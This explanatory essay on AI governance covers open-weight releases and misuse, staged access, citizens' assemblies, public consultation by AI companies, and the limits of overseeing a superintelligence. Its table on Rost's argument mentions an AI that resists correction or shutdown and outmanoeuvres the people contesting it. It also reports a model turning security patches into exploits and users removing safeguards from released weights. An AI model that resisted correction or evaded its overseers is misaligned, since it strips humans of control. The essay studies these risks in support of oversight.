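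Competition among model developers is more limited. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models and many more of open ones, but only the most successful open models find many users. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Open models may still limit what the closed companies can charge, and so how much they can spend on the race. But a company that expects a free model to match its product within months has a stronger reason to release its next model quickly.

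Open weights do least to spread computing power. Users can run a published model without relying on its developer, but they need chips, and most will rent them from a cloud company. Bostrom noted that giving software away can be profitable if it raises demand for something else the company sells. Amazon, for instance, publishes an open-weight model and rents out computing power. Cheaper models could therefore strengthen the companies that own the data centres.

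### Does a downloaded model give its users control?

A downloaded model gives its users control over their own copy. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. Nobody could have switched off copies running on the customers' own machines. Users of an open-weight model can also keep their data private and avoid unannounced changes. For example, Anthropic once adopted a policy that could make some answers worse, without telling them, for users who seemed to be training competing systems, and dropped it only after researchers protested.

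Running the best open-weight models takes expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Tunguz (2026). Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. People without such hardware usually run much smaller models. The average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

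Someone who cannot run a large open model can rent it from a hosting company and move to another if the terms get worse. This is an advantage over a closed model that one company controls, provided that several hosts compete. But users still depend on the developer for the next version, because a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. They often do not know what data the current version was trained on. Models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none provided all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

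Open weights let people decide how they use AI but give them very little say in what developers build next. A public consortium in Switzerland went further by training its own model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code. Other groups can learn from that project and, with enough computing power, repeat it.

### A release that nobody can undo

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these, and skilled users can remove its built-in safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, a single mistaken release might be catastrophic.

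Withholding a model only helps if it delays the people who would misuse it. A government's hackers may steal the weights or use a foreign model, whereas the volunteers who maintain important software may have no substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares these delays. In its main example, sophisticated attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and defenders take about 17. After a year of restriction, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would therefore add more to the defenders' expected capability at the one-year point than to the sophisticated attackers'. But it would add the most to that of amateur attackers, who would otherwise have almost no chance of having a substitute by then.

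Commey compares four policies by subtracting expected harm from benefit. The first column of figures gives each policy's score in the main example, where higher is better. The second shows how often each policy was best when the model's assumptions varied.

| Policy | Score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% of 2,048 cases |
| Immediate public release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
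| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate public release with few restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are not probabilities. A wider range of assumptions raises the share for controlled access to 32%. In the model, safeguards help because they deter amateurs, even though experts can remove them.

The model is useful for deciding what to measure before a release, but it cannot settle what to do with AGI. It covers only what happens after a developer has built the system, so it leaves out how open release affects the race. Its users must also supply a value for the harm of an irreversible disaster. Someone who thinks that a release could lead to extinction would set this value so high that controlled access comes out better in nearly every case, unless attackers would soon get an equally dangerous system anyway.

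### Staged access and a research commons

A head start for defenders works only if they use it quickly. In Commey's main example, defenders with early access need about five months on average to deploy protection, and they have a 72% chance of finishing before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years and attackers need only three months to get a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time.

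The lag of open-weight models already provides this kind of head start. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model has the hacking skills closed models had half a year earlier. Developers of closed models can use that time to help defenders find and repair flaws, but the experiment with browser fixes suggests repairs must also reach users faster.

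Staged access is safer if the developer keeps the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week. If outsiders instead use the model on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off anyone who abuses it. But the developer then chooses who gets access, which brings back the problem of concentrated control. An independent body could choose the users, but this would work only if the developer honoured its decisions.

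Governments could also forbid releasing the weights of models above some level of danger. Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would leave the leading Chinese models available, so it would do little to prevent misuse unless China adopted a similar rule.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues for a better-funded alternative to the closed companies. He accepts that misuse could be catastrophic and does not call for openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power, technical support and access to the best models they need to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could then challenge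 the closed companies' safety claims without joining those companies.

Konwinski compares AI with the internet, which stayed open because its designers chose protocols that anyone could use. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, since a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while each new generation of models needs another huge investment. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets but hopes that scarcity would lead researchers to methods the companies overlook.

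If the commons found and published such a method, the leading companies could apply it with far more computing power. The commons would then have sped up the race without gaining much control. This danger is smaller for research on safety, evaluation and verification. The commons would therefore need rules on what to publish and someone independent to apply them. Konwinski's essay provides neither, and it gives no budget. The new European laboratory EFAI has pledges of about €160 million a year, which is far too little to train a frontier model but enough to pay several hundred researchers to examine models built by others.

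## Can the public take part in the decisions?

A research commons would involve more scientists in AI development but leave everyone else outside. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of US adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

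Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions in private. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Some respondents may have objected mainly to data centres, so the figure could overstate support for slowing research.

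Polls give the public no power, and people may answer them after a few seconds' thought. Elected legislatures can pass binding rules, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois are so far the main ones for frontier developers in the United States. But no state legislature can set the pace of AI for the world. Worldwide share ownership would give most people income but few votes.

### A citizens' assembly for humanity

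A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite many people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar forums worldwide. According to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, assemblies get their legitimacy from resembling the population far more closely than elected bodies do.

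In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They describe two linked races, in which the American and Chinese governments each fear being the first to slow down, and American companies use the race with China as an excuse to avoid binding rules at home.

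Landemore and Tang, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think the players are in a stag hunt, so each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. This trust requires verification and a witness they all believe. Embedded evaluators can do some of the checking, but they work at a company's invitation and judge it by risk thresholds it wrote itself, which will not reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of both sides might be more credible.

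In two earlier essays, Landemore had described how a global assembly might work. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) suggested that randomly selected people from around the world should agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write specific policies. The United Nations would commission the process, and experts in AI and participatory democracy would help design and run it, along with former assembly members from rich and poor countries.

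In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a faster version with three stages. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and never do, and produce a draft "constitution" within months. People from many countries would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft.

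The first stage depends on the companies that the assembly is meant to be independent of, because they would own both the chatbots that ask the questions and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist in which 25 frontier models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries of a large survey. She would use several models, keep a record of where they disagree, and rely on the later stages to correct mistakes. Comparing models might expose one model's bias, but not a bias they all share.

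A global assembly would also lack legal force. Landemore compares its authority to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Courts can't enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners have invoked it for decades. Countries that refused to take part in the assembly could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. This threat would be weak against the United States, because its companies design most of the chips and lead most of the research.

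Earlier citizens' assemblies had the most influence when someone with power had to act on their advice. In Ireland, assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to referendums that changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. There is no world electorate to vote on a global assembly's proposals and no world parliament to make them law.

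The United States and China would have the least reason to obey a global assembly. If an assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 170 members would come from China and 42 from the United States. This is fair to other countries, which also bear the risks, but it gives the two leading AI powers only about a fifth of the seats. American officials could also argue that Chinese members were not free to speak their minds, and the Chinese government is unlikely to welcome a plan whose co-author is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

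Some critics think assemblies are the wrong model of democracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that supporters of deliberation idealise citizens as calm, well-informed reasoners who set aside their own interests. Farrell and Han would pay more attention to organised groups that fight over what they want. On 29 September 2026, while AI executives had lunch with President Trump at the White House, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco. Protesters do not represent the population as an assembly does, but unlike an assembly without powers, they can make a politician fear losing an election.

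### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a trial called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The company trained one experimental model on each set. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias than the other and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

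The trial had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. But as Landemore points out, a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution with advice from the model and some outside experts, and without advice from the public.

Anthropic's largest consultation reached many more people but gave them no proposal to vote on. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The participants were users who chose to respond, so they do not represent the public.

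OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave grants to ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants. Each team recruited its own participants and tested a way of collecting public views on how AI should behave, so the programme produced methods rather than one public decision. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025 OpenAI reported another exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged how its models should answer contested questions. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they disagreed.

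Meta's forums came closer to a citizens' assembly, because participants discussed the issues with each other. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 randomly selected Meta users from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed topics such as how chatbots should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep users' data. Participants gave their opinions after the discussions, but Meta made the decisions.

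These trials all concerned how AI products should behave or what people want from them. None covered whether a company should build a more capable model, or how fast. A company could follow the public's wishes on every question about how its chatbot behaves while racing to superintelligence against the wishes of most of the same people. Companies also kept the right to choose the questions and ignore the answers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI are. An exercise that only informs a company is near the bottom of any such scale, however many people take part.

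The companies may have stopped there for commercial reasons. Letting people help write a chatbot's rules costs little, whereas a company could lose months of sales and its technical lead if the public voted to delay its next model. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell agrees that the profit motive helps to explain why so little has come of the debate, but he rejects the cynical view that the debate is only for show, because many of the people involved sincerely believe in it.

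Public bodies have not gone further than the companies. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was being prepared, but that its first subject would be climate. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. It published a white paper in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it is still asking for a place in the talks.

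A company could give the public real power without waiting for the UN. After OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argued in IAI's *We need to democratize AI* for corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. Anthropic, for example, could let a citizens' assembly choose some members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would give the assembly some influence over who sits on the company's board, though shareholders could still take that power away.

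### What specialists thought of five global models

In late 2023, the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked specialists rather than the public to rate how effective five ways of governing AGI would be. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the participants as 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries. The results below come from its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

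| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups that uses narrow AI systems to help it govern AGI | 51% | 19% | 179 |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing international bodies | 47% | 25% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that many developers create and nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
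| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

No model won clear support. A central UN agency and a system without a central owner received almost equal support, although they are nearly opposites. The proposal to gather the chips in a few centres, which resembles Belfield's original plan for a joint laboratory, divided respondents most. One thought it would create a very attractive target for hackers, and another thought countries outside the treaty could still build AGI.

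Respondents agreed more about safeguards than about institutions. For example, 70% gave nine or ten out of ten to a requirement that people and automatic systems be able to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules.

The sample is too small and unusual to support a ranking. Even if the 180 people had been chosen at random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, and the project recruited them through its own network. According to the published report, 338 people signed in, but only 229 of them answered any question. Of those who gave their sex, 76% were men. About 3% of participants came from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Participants could also read each other's comments and revise their answers, which helps a group learn but makes the answers less independent.

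None of the five models gave randomly chosen citizens a role. Yet the survey seems to have had more influence at the United Nations than the campaigns for public assemblies. According to The Millennium Project, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Jerome Glenn, the project's researcher, to chair a panel on AGI because of the survey. The panel's members were also experts.

### Can people oversee what they cannot understand?

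Public control has a more basic problem if AI becomes far more capable than the people who are supposed to control it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, which lets citizens follow a ruler's reasons and recognise an abuse of power.

Rost tests this assumption on an imaginary superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether states keep a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or abolish the role and would have to renew it regularly. Rost assumes the AI would try to do its job properly, so the test concerns what can go wrong even if researchers solve alignment. Rost applies six safeguards and sorts the problems by what might fix them.

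| Safeguard | What it requires | Problem under superintelligence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for a decision | The reasons may be beyond human understanding | A new theory of legitimacy |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest decisions, so nobody has unchecked power over them | The AI can outmanoeuvre anyone who contests it | A new theory of what control means |
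| Subsidiarity | A higher authority does only what lower ones cannot | The AI does everything better, so its role keeps growing | Better design |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down the whole system | Everyone depends on one AI | Better design |
| Accountability | Decision-makers explain themselves and face penalties | Overseers cannot check the explanation | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | The AI may be able to resist | Technical progress, if it is possible |

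The first four failures are structural, meaning they follow from the gap in ability and not from the limits of current technology. For legitimacy, the crucial distinction is between hidden reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, but not to let it determine a sentence. Its developer kept the method secret for commercial reasons. Publishing the method would have solved that problem, but publication would not help if no human could understand the method. Rost accepts that legitimacy becomes a technical problem too if better tools can make a superintelligence's reasoning understandable.

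Better design could keep the AI's role from growing and make people less dependent on one system. Legislatures might give a successful AI more and more tasks, so a constitution could make its mandate hard to extend. A crisis might tempt officials to let the AI exceed its powers, so they could agree on emergency rules beforehand. An independent body could settle disputes about where the AI's mandate ends. Several superintelligences with different goals could check each other, but people would still have to decide which one to believe when they disagreed, and the systems might all share a hidden flaw.

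The safeguards may also fail together. A central bank's reasoning can be hard to follow, but legislators can still see whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a new one. Suppose three such checks each miss an abuse 20% of the time. All three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they always fail together because the overseers can't judge what they are overseeing. Rost expects something like this joint failure under superintelligence, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to judge what the AI does.

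One objection is that Rost decides the result in advance by applying democratic tests to something that, by definition, nobody can understand. Rost replies that existing institutions pass some of the tests and fail others. This shows that the tests are reasonable for human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed them. Rost's better reply is that the exercise is useful because it reveals an assumption that political theorists never had to state.

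Rost's argument is about AI that holds public authority, whereas an assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose would oversee the people who build AI. Executives and researchers have human minds, and citizens can question them. But questioning them will help less as AI does more of the research. If AI led nearly all of a company's research, the company might be unable to explain its own next model.

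### What an assembly could still decide

Citizens do not have to understand a technology in detail to decide what risks they will accept for its benefits. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to such judgements, which rarely require members to diagnose an urgent technical problem. According to Austin, Sam Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. An AI executive has no special expertise in deciding how many bad things to accept or who should suffer them.

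An assembly would still depend on experts for the facts, and whoever chose the experts could steer the result. Members would also need a way to handle disagreements between experts, such as METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. They could hear both sides, as a jury does, but this works only while some independent experts understand the AI system.

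The best answer to Rost is that an assembly could act before superintelligence exists. It might recommend that nobody train a system whose important decisions independent evaluators cannot follow. Members would not need to understand superintelligence to adopt this rule, because the lack of understanding would be the reason to stop. A standing rule would also suit an assembly because it would be too slow to review every new model. The French climate convention took about nine months, longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

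Such a rule would delay the benefits of AI and would be hard to apply. Inspectors would need a reliable test to tell whether they understood a system or had only been given a plausible explanation, and states would have to enforce the result.

Landemore has argued that diverse groups can make better decisions than individual experts. Rost notes that this argument assumes everyone involved thinks in broadly the same way, so it may not apply when comparing people with a superintelligence. It does apply when comparing a varied group of citizens with a few executives who have similar careers and a financial interest in the answer. An assembly is therefore much better placed to decide whether and how fast to build a superintelligence than to supervise one afterwards, when it might have to rely on the system's own account of what it was doing.
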